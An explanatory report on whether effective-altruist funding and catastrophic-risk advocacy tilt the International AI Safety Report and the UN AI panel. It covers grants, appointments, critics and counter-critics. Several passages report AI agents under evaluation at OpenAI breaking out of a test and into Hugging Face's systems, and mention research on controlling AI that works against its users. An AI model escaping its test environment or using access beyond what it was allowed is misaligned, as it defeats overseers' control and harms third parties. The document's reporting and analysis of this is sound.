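# Whether catastrophic-risk advocacy and philanthropy tilt international AI risk assessments

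## The two assessments and the funders of catastrophic-risk research

Two international bodies write scientific assessments of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for the world's governments. A group of governments launched the older one, the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of the newer one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), in February 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

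Critics hold that both bodies give too much weight to catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or loss of human control over AI. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The critics say this is because the leaders and writers come from a research community that safety campaigners and donors from the effective altruist movement did much to build. Defenders answer that the relevant expertise is in this community. The dispute is partly about facts concerning money, appointments and texts, and partly about what should count as bias.

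### The Safety Report

The summit at Bletchley Park closed with a statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), in which the countries present agreed to support a report on "frontier AI". The term means the most capable general-purpose AI (models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks). The writers would summarise the best existing research without producing their own, cover only frontier models, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Britain commissioned Bengio as chair and promised to supply the secretariat. Governments would nominate an Expert Advisory Panel to comment on drafts.

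An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, judged it the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the subject. But they noted that it covered only risks and only the most advanced systems, that only a few dozen countries, most of them high-income, took part, and that the UK government alone had set the procedures. An early complaint about the report's tone came from a government's own representative, Ireland's nominee, who published a short dissent calling the general tone "excessively negative". The paper's praise deserves slightly less weight because Claire Dennis, one of its two lead authors, also appears in the secretariat list of the next edition.

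The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. It covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as well as bias, privacy, copyright, market concentration and environmental damage. The second edition appeared in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) confined it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but kept fake content, unreliable systems, jobs and human autonomy. They explained that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the UN Panel would be looking at the broader concerns.

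This history bears on any charge of bias, because the Safety Report centres on severe risks partly at the request of governments at Bletchley, and any other group of writers would have had the same mandate. But the mandate does not fully explain the report's scope. The 2025 edition also covered copyright and pollution under it, so leaving them out a year later was a choice, which Bengio and colleagues say they made after extensive consultation.

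Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila run the secretariat. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a government body that tests advanced models. Mila is the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

### The UN Panel

The idea of a UN panel took shape during the Safety Report's first year. Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single process could be fast, technically deep and politically inclusive at once. They proposed pairing a broad UN assessment that scientists and member states would write together, as in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with a narrow annual report on advanced AI by independent scientists. They also saw a risk that a report on advanced AI alone might rank those risks above others without any argument for that ranking.

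The UN General Assembly followed half of this advice. Its resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with a broad remit, the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI outside the military domain. It did not give governments the line-by-line approval they have over climate summaries. The members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. According to the panel's *FAQ*, an open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

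Within about three months, the members held a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings, and on 1 July 2026 they released a preliminary report. The first comprehensive report is to follow in 2027. In the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers seven domains, including health and education, economics, human rights and child safety. The panel also warns that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The text represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

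On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the first of the shorter thematic briefs that the resolution allows, announcing it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably keep AI agents under control, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. Almost any panel on AI choosing a subject in the weeks after such an event would probably have chosen this one, though a critic may take the choice as a sign of the Panel's leanings.

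Neither body recommends policy. The UK government ruled recommendations out at Bletchley, and both full editions kept to that; the General Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A mistaken assessment can still do harm, because experts can affect what governments do through the risks they describe at length, the risks they leave out and the words they choose for how likely each one is. Others will draw the practical conclusions. When the preliminary report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged its readers to use the evidence to act together "without delay".

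### Effective altruism and its AI funders

Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good per unit of money or effort. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The founders tried to calculate which causes save the most lives per dollar.

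The same arithmetic led part of the movement to AI. With 8 billion people alive, work that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, and far more if future generations count too. Many adherents came to think that advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless researchers find ways to keep it obedient to human instructions and values, and that few people were working on this. The weak point in the calculation is the probability, which nobody can measure the way they can measure deaths from malaria. Many effective altruists have stayed with global health or animal welfare.

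Three funders recur in the dispute. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a leading funder of AI safety work and also funds causes unrelated to AI. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, now funds research on existential risk and was an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, makes research grants and runs campaigns. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI models, and Bengio was among those who signed. The institute shares people and concerns with effective altruism but is not an arm of it.

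None of the three funders is listed as a donor in the UN Panel's preliminary report, which names only the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Critics mostly accuse the funders of indirect influence, through grants that built the careers and institutes from which assessment bodies now recruit.

The movement's name has become an insult in American politics. Forlini describes a series of attacks by Trump administration officials in September 2026. Critics of the administration see these attacks as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Whether someone accepts or rejects the label is therefore poor evidence, and documented links are better.

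### What "independent" can mean

Both bodies call their experts independent, and the word covers at least three different things.

Independence from companies means that no firm with a stake in the findings pays or directs the experts. The 2026 Safety Report lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as reviewers of drafts, but none of them employs a member of the writing team. The UN Panel meets this standard less clearly. Its press release of 1 July 2026 describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), yet the FAQ counts people from the private sector among them. A member on a company's payroll has something to gain or lose, so for that member independence can only mean that the company gives no instructions.

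Both bodies also have strong formal independence from governments. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the UK government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists, and the members of the UN panel have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. In practice, the Safety Report has close ties to the UK government, which holds the copyright and whose officials staff half of the secretariat. Those officials work at AISI, and according to its *Fourth progress report*, Bengio has sat on its External Advisory Board together with the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Given these ties, the claim of independence rests on the writers' control of the text rather than on distance from the state, though none of this shows that an official altered a finding.

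Another kind of independence is independence from prior commitments. A prior commitment is a public position or research programme that a member already has and that the assessment could confirm or undermine. A conflict of interest, by contrast, is a personal stake, usually financial, that could distort a member's judgement.

Suppose a panel of seven university professors must report on how likely advanced AI is to escape human control. None owns shares in an AI company or advises one, and no ministry pays or instructs them. Each has spent ten years on research that makes sense only if such an escape is possible. They are independent of companies and governments, but they are judging the premise of their own work. The same would be true of seven professors who had spent the decade writing that such fears are a distraction. Experts with no prior commitments may well not have worked on the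 question, so a panel can only declare or balance these commitments, not exclude everyone who has them.

The official assurances mostly concern the influence of companies and governments, while critics mostly object to prior commitments. Both sides can therefore be right about "independence" and still disagree about whether the assessments are sound.

### Ties and tilt

A tie is a documented link between a person, or the person's employer, and a funder or advocacy group: a grant, a salary, a fellowship, a seat on a board. It does not show what the person believes. (A signature under an open letter is a public position, so it counts as a prior commitment and not as a tie.)

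A tilt is a systematic difference between what a panel writes and what an equally competent panel, chosen without regard to ties, would write. The second panel would still include people with ties, at about the rate found in the reference pool, the group of qualified people with which a panel's make-up is compared. If 40 of 100 qualified people had ties, a panel of 30 drawn at random from those 100 would have about 12 members with ties. If the real panel had 24, that would call for an explanation, but it would not establish a tilt, because people with and without ties might read the evidence alike and write the same report.

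A tie is also weak evidence because a list of grants looks the same whether a grant changed a researcher's views, the funder chose the researcher for existing views, or the researcher's knowledge of the subject led to both the grant and the views.

The definition also misses a kind of influence that is central to much of the dispute. If donors paid to train most of the people who now count as qualified, the reference pool itself carries the donors' influence. A panel drawn at random from that pool would then show no tilt, however much the money had shaped the field. Defenders can say that such a panel reflects current expert opinion, but critics can object that donors shaped that opinion.

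For ties to produce a tilt, roughly the following would have to happen, in this order:

1. Donors pay for posts, fellowships and institutes in catastrophic-risk research, and so influence who becomes an expert.
2. Governments, or the members of a panel, choose a chair from among these experts.
3. Those who appoint the writers and reviewers draw on people with ties more heavily than the reference pool would lead one to expect.
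4. The resulting group weighs the evidence differently from how another competent group would have weighed it.
5. The difference reaches the page, in the topics covered, the evidence admitted or the wording of likelihoods.
6. Rules on disclosure, balance and dissent fail to correct it.

Some versions of the charge do not depend on the whole chain. For instance, a chair with no ties could still recruit from a field that donors had shaped. But every version requires a difference in judgement that survives into the published text, and lists of grants and employers cannot show that on their own.

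## Who says the assessments are tilted, and what each critic claims

The critics agree that a small circle of donors has too much influence on how governments think about AI, but they disagree about what that influence does. Scholars who study AI's present harms say talk of catastrophe draws attention away from discrimination, labour and privacy. US officials and other opponents of regulation say the donors' network exaggerates danger to slow AI down. Others, including some who fear catastrophe, say the effective altruist movement is too close to AI companies to judge them.

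Most of these critics write about Washington or the movement as a whole. Few have written about the Safety Report or the UN Panel, so their arguments have to be adapted to apply to the assessments, and some don't fit well.

### Fellows, grants and government posts

The dispute predates both bodies. In a 2022 Wired essay, *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that effective altruism, in the name of safety, was helping to create a race to spread harmful systems. She noted that 80,000 Hours, the movement's career advice service, ranked AI safety research and AI governance as the two best careers.

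The charge reached Washington in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. The three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

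The fellowships were a small part of the spending. Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and in the spring of 2023 it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the US government. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend that money. In September 2023 he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic.

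A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight still called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because the fellows worked on rules in which their funder had a stake. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs or choose the offices where fellows worked. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that only partly supports this reply. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

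Politico gave much stronger evidence of the placements than of their effects. The senators' offices that answered said they made their own decisions. Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown largely because so few staff in Washington understood the technology. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some had worked on export controls for advanced chips, a policy that many effective altruists favour. Others had published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

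Similar disputes arose over the government bodies that work on AI safety. Politico wrote in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Of the article's claims, this is the most relevant to the Safety Report, which Britain commissioned a few weeks later, but Politico gave it one sentence, with no names or numbers.

The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new US export controls and an executive action expected the following week. That December, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) how it would choose which outside groups to fund for AI safety research. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff had threatened to resign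 over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the new US AI Safety Institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise its objectivity. The government appointed him the next month.

People on the funders' side have claimed some of this influence. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes*, on the movement's online forum, that most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included the international network of AI safety institutes and the chip export controls. He did not say that his employer had paid all these people. Still, the British institute in that network supplies half of the Safety Report's secretariat, so his remark is better evidence that safety advocacy has a route to the report than anything Politico printed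 about Britain.

### Crowding out present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said the two sets of issues compete because Congress gets "one shot" at a technology issue and then stops paying attention.

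These critics argue that governments have little attention to give, that donors have raised the share of it that goes to catastrophic risk, and that the case for acting on present harms is at least as strong. If all three claims hold, governments neglect harms that they ought to address. RAND's spokesman disputed the first, saying that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is more plausible for a long report than for a legislature, because adding a chapter on discrimination to an assessment is much easier than passing a second law in Congress.

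The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes a fuller version of this criticism. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) objects to the calculation that led many effective altruists to focus on AI. It argues that the probability of extinction used in the calculation is a personal judgement, not an observed frequency, and that human dignity and basic rights count for very little in practice because they cannot easily be included. It also describes an "illusion of neutrality", in which putting extinction first appears to take no side because everybody agrees that extinction would be bad.

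Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method favours dangers with a short, simple chain of causes. AI that violates human rights could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy could then fail to handle a later catastrophe. They find this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI that escapes control, yet it gets far less attention. They concede that it would take empirical research to show how common the bias is.

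These arguments count against ranking causes by expected value, but governments asked for the Safety Report to summarise research. For the objection to apply, someone would have to show that the writers chose their topics or emphasis by similar reasoning. The first texts do not suggest that they did. As Bengio summarised it in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition covered bias, the labour market, privacy, copyright and environmental effects along with loss of control. Critics have better evidence in the 2026 edition, which drops several of these subjects.

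Some scholars who share the worry about crowding out have also worked on the Safety Report. Raji is an author of the interim edition, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, as is Christiano, whose appointment caused the trouble at NIST. The Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor led a section on open models. In Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, he complained of a "drastic shift" in recent years from evidence-based safety to speculation about existential risk, yet he called the report an important evidence-based overview. As a contributor, he had some reason to speak well of it, but he did not think the problem he saw in the wider debate had spoiled the report.

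### Exaggerating danger to slow AI

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Sacks relied on a funding map by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to a few donors linked to effective altruism. Sacks also cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

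The polls do not support that conclusion. China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, and any of these could affect what people think of AI. The $1 billion also covers research on the risk as well as publicity. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears the donors are known for. This was a good reply in 2025, but it is weaker now because Forlini cites a September 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

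By then the administration had taken up Sacks's theme. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned and warned in a series of posts that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of such fears. He said the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

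The attacks broadened the following week, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Scribner (2026) explained in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the administration's stated concern was that this view of safety would put the United States behind China.

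Writers outside government supplied more of the argument:

- Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, objected that it gives no special place to one's own country, species or children, and compared its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard.
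- The emerging field of outside safety evaluators reminded the Foundation for Freedom Online of what it regards as the censorship of social media. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and singled out METR, which tests models for Anthropic.
- A student newspaper, the Stanford Review, alleged outright coordination. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, linked the groups that had helped organise an open letter from AI company employees to effective altruist donors, through past jobs, grants and political donations.

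The Stanford Review's argument is the easiest of these to check. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed on 21 July that AI agents had broken out of a test. Members of Congress introduced bills within two days, and more than a thousand employees had signed the letter within a week. Wang takes this speed and the ties as evidence of a premeditated effort. But people who had worried about such an event for years would also have reacted quickly, without anyone directing them. Part of Wang's evidence is that an organiser has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015, which shows only a long-standing interest.

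Insults aside, the critics argue that a network with common funders and a common outlook wants AI to slow down, that the main warnings come from this network, and that the warnings are therefore exaggerated. That conclusion doesn't follow, because people can want a slowdown because they have looked at the evidence and found it alarming. To show exaggeration, a critic has to compare the network's claims about the risk with what the evidence supports. Michael briefly addressed the risk itself, while Sankar mainly discussed the movement's values and who would control the technology.

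The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had demanded extra safeguards on military uses of its models. Michael had helped lead the failed negotiations, and by September the department had declared the company a threat to the US supply chain and the two sides were in court. Still, the administration did not dismiss the risks altogether. In October its AI task force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The task force assigned Michael to set up incident reporting.

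### Too close to the companies

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the magazine AI Frontiers published nearly the opposite complaint. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had made a related charge in the same magazine in September. His essay, *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. His organisation ran the 2023 statement on extinction risk after receiving $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

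The financial and personal ties behind this complaint are on record. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Politico reported in 2023 that Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board and that Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy's spokesman responded that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

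His promise covers personal profit, but the movement's causes will still have more to spend if the company does well. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of two main channels through which new AI fortunes were likely to reach charity. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former insider who is now a fierce critic, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) and said its share sale would send the movement billions. That overstates a real connection. Scribner notes that early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, but that neither Daniela Amodei nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist.

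From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruist money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. This criticism is more about circular funding than about companies, and it matters for the assessments if the same donors fund both the research a panel cites and the people who judge that research.

AlgorithmWatch suggests how closeness to companies could unintentionally affect a text. According to Loi and colleagues, warnings about superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields) often treat its arrival as inevitable, which leaves out the question of whether anyone should build it. They add that the risk of extinction costs companies little because it threatens no current product, while rules on discrimination or manipulation would cost them something now.

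### What each charge would lead one to expect

If these critics were right about the Safety Report or the UN Panel, a reader would find different faults in the text.

| Charge | Fault to expect in an assessment | Evidence against the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe crowds out present harms | Little or nothing on discrimination, labour and privacy | Full treatment of these harms beside the catastrophic ones |
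| The network exaggerates danger | Catastrophe made to look likelier or nearer than the evidence supports | Cautious wording where evidence is thin, or events that outrun the forecasts |
| The movement is too close to companies | Company failures played down, and a halt to development never considered | Specific, prominent criticism of companies |

The first two faults can easily occur together, since a writer who overestimates the risk of extinction will probably give it too many pages. The last two are harder to combine. The UN Panel devoted its first thematic brief to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Critics who think the danger is exaggerated could cite that choice as evidence, but it is awkward for those who expect the Panel to spare the companies. The Panel declined to predict a severe loss of control in the brief, which doesn't help either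 group much.

The same conflict arises over licensing, the policy that worried Raji most in 2023. She expected licences for advanced AI to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other firms could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that such rules would burden those companies and help smaller ones. Opponents of regulation mostly agree with him about the burden and object to it. Licences could slow the whole industry while protecting its leaders, so Raji and Sacks could both be right about the effects, but the donors' main aim cannot be both to help the companies and to hold them back.

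Adding up the complaints is therefore a mistake. An assessment criticized by AlgorithmWatch, the Pentagon and Williams would not be three times as suspect as one criticized by only one of them. Some changes that would satisfy one critic would annoy another. More pages on discrimination might please Raji, for example, but would not satisfy an official who thinks the report is already too gloomy.

Few of these critics name an international panel. Politico, AlgorithmWatch and the Stanford Review discuss national policy or the movement at large, and Sacks's complaint was about American opinion. The September attacks concerned American regulation and the Pentagon's suppliers. Williams and Hendrycks criticize the movement and the companies. The more direct criticism of the Safety Report comes from Ireland's nominee, who objected to the interim edition's tone, and from researchers at Umeå University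 in Sweden, who object to its approach. Readers can check both objections against the text. The critics who write about money and networks say more about how a tilt might have arisen, but they have not shown that the assessments are tilted.

### Who spreads the attacks, and whether that matters

Tyler Johnston, who writes for the newsletter Model Republic, applied the critics' method to the critics themselves in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that had attacked AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including attacks on METR and claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. These arguments were old, but posts making each one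 spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

The most active accounts included people and groups tied to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political organisations that the AI industry funds, including Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston concludes that the accusation of a well-funded influence campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets.

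He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying hard to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He also acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and that a few were on the left and regarded safety fears as the industry's own hype. Because he searched for accounts that were promoting the attacks, his sample cannot show what share of all criticism comes from people with industry ties. The spike doesn't prove coordination either, because Coxon's posts had well over 100 million views and a great many people were responding to them at once. The Stanford Review's timeline has the same weakness.

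A later investigation found signs of payment, which would be stronger evidence than timing. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including some that attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no disclosure, but one had a disclosure that named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

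Both camps now spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, and Innovation Council Action, which has Sacks's approval, planned to spend over $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. On the other side, Hashim and Irwin found in October that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. If either camp treats the other's funding as a scandal, it invites questions about its own.

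An old reply to all such charges is that the source of an argument does not settle whether it is true. Adelstein applied this to the donors, arguing that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". The same reasoning applies to the critics, since the Safety Report could still be tilted even if Andreessen Horowitz paid for every post about the "doomer cult".

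The source of an argument matters to people who cannot check the argument themselves. A roofer who says that a roof leaks may be right, but he has something to gain, so the owner would be sensible to get a second opinion. Ministers who read the Safety Report are in the owner's position. They cannot go through the research behind it, so they depend on the writers to have chosen and weighed it fairly.

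## How philanthropic money decides who becomes an expert

Ministers rely on a panel's writers, most of whom have already spent years on the subject. In research on catastrophic AI risk, Coefficient Giving or one of a few other private donors often funded those years of work, so donors influenced who would count as an expert long before any government drew up a list of candidates.

### From a donor's priority to a panel's authors

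Donors base their grants on what they think is urgent. Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive soon and that the world is not ready for it. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that the organisation launched a team in 2025 to plan for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. Researchers who expect slower progress can still apply, because its other AI teams plan for a range of dates.

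The money then goes to people early in their careers. Coefficient Giving offers fellowships and scholarships, supports organisers of local groups, and funds career changes. Smaller funds do similar work. One listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for applicants, gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. A grant of that size can determine whether a student spends the next few years on AI safety or something else.

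Larger grants fund the organisations where these people work. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, got $28.7 million over three years, partly to expand its technical team, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for founders to start new organisations that take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", and the donor hopes many of them will come from frontier AI companies.

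The institutes produce papers, data and evaluators. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The UN Panel chose the incident for its first thematic brief, and anyone writing about it would want to read the outside investigators. Redwood depends heavily on a single donor, Coefficient Giving, whose staff have since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on the growth of AI, is in a similar position. It is getting $68 million from Coefficient Giving over three years, more than twice what it received in the previous four.

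A panel choosing authors will look for publications, reputation and experience with the latest models. People who have been paid to work on the subject for five years will usually have more of all three. Philanthropic funding can therefore affect who is chosen even if no donor recommends anyone and the panel does not know who paid for the work.

Only a few people make the first decisions in this process. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organisation approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, 12 days after their first conversation. A public research council would normally send such a proposal to outside scientists and take months to decide. Fast approval suits a donor who thinks time is short, but it gives more weight to the judgement of a few grantmakers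 and to any blind spots they share.

### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Annual spending differs from these commitments because several of the biggest grants run for two or three years.

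The other funders are smaller. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* lists $150 million since 2019 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit that funds work on AI conflict, misuse and the welfare of AI systems, made about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum.

Critics prefer a single total, and the best-known one comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose funding map Sacks used. In a 2023 Techdirt article, she put effective altruist funding for work on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars since 2014. Fortune (2025) reported that the figure was more than $1 billion by November 2025. In October 2026, "Nearly $3 Billion", an article in her newsletter AI Panic, raised it to $2.879 billion and attributed about 71% to Coefficient Giving.

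That share comes to about $2.04 billion. Coefficient Giving reports committing $519 million across 2024 and 2025, and the amount it expected to commit in 2026 would bring the total to just over $1.5 billion. Grants from before 2024 could account for much of the rest. The October figure is therefore about right only if it includes most of the expected 2026 money, much of which had not yet paid for any research.

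Several things could make a total of this kind too high or too low:

- Funders give to one another. Tallinn has given money to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants of its own, so adding up every funder's grants can count the same dollar twice.
- Some grants are not public. Weiss-Blatt built her 2023 count from public data, and the compiler of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, who also worked from public grants, did not know the total of the others.
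- The boundary is a matter of choice. Loi and colleagues counted $336 million from Open Philanthropy for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Weiss-Blatt's total of over $1 billion, from about the same time, covered more donors and a wider range of activities.

Estimates of this spending vary widely depending on what is counted. The Bull Moose Project, an American conservative group, reported that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. That total includes more than $611 million in political donations. Given the donor's own figures, AI safety grants seem unlikely to make up most of the remainder. Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments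 to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, would give $4.5 billion over three years to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which is more than Weiss-Blatt's whole total for AI.

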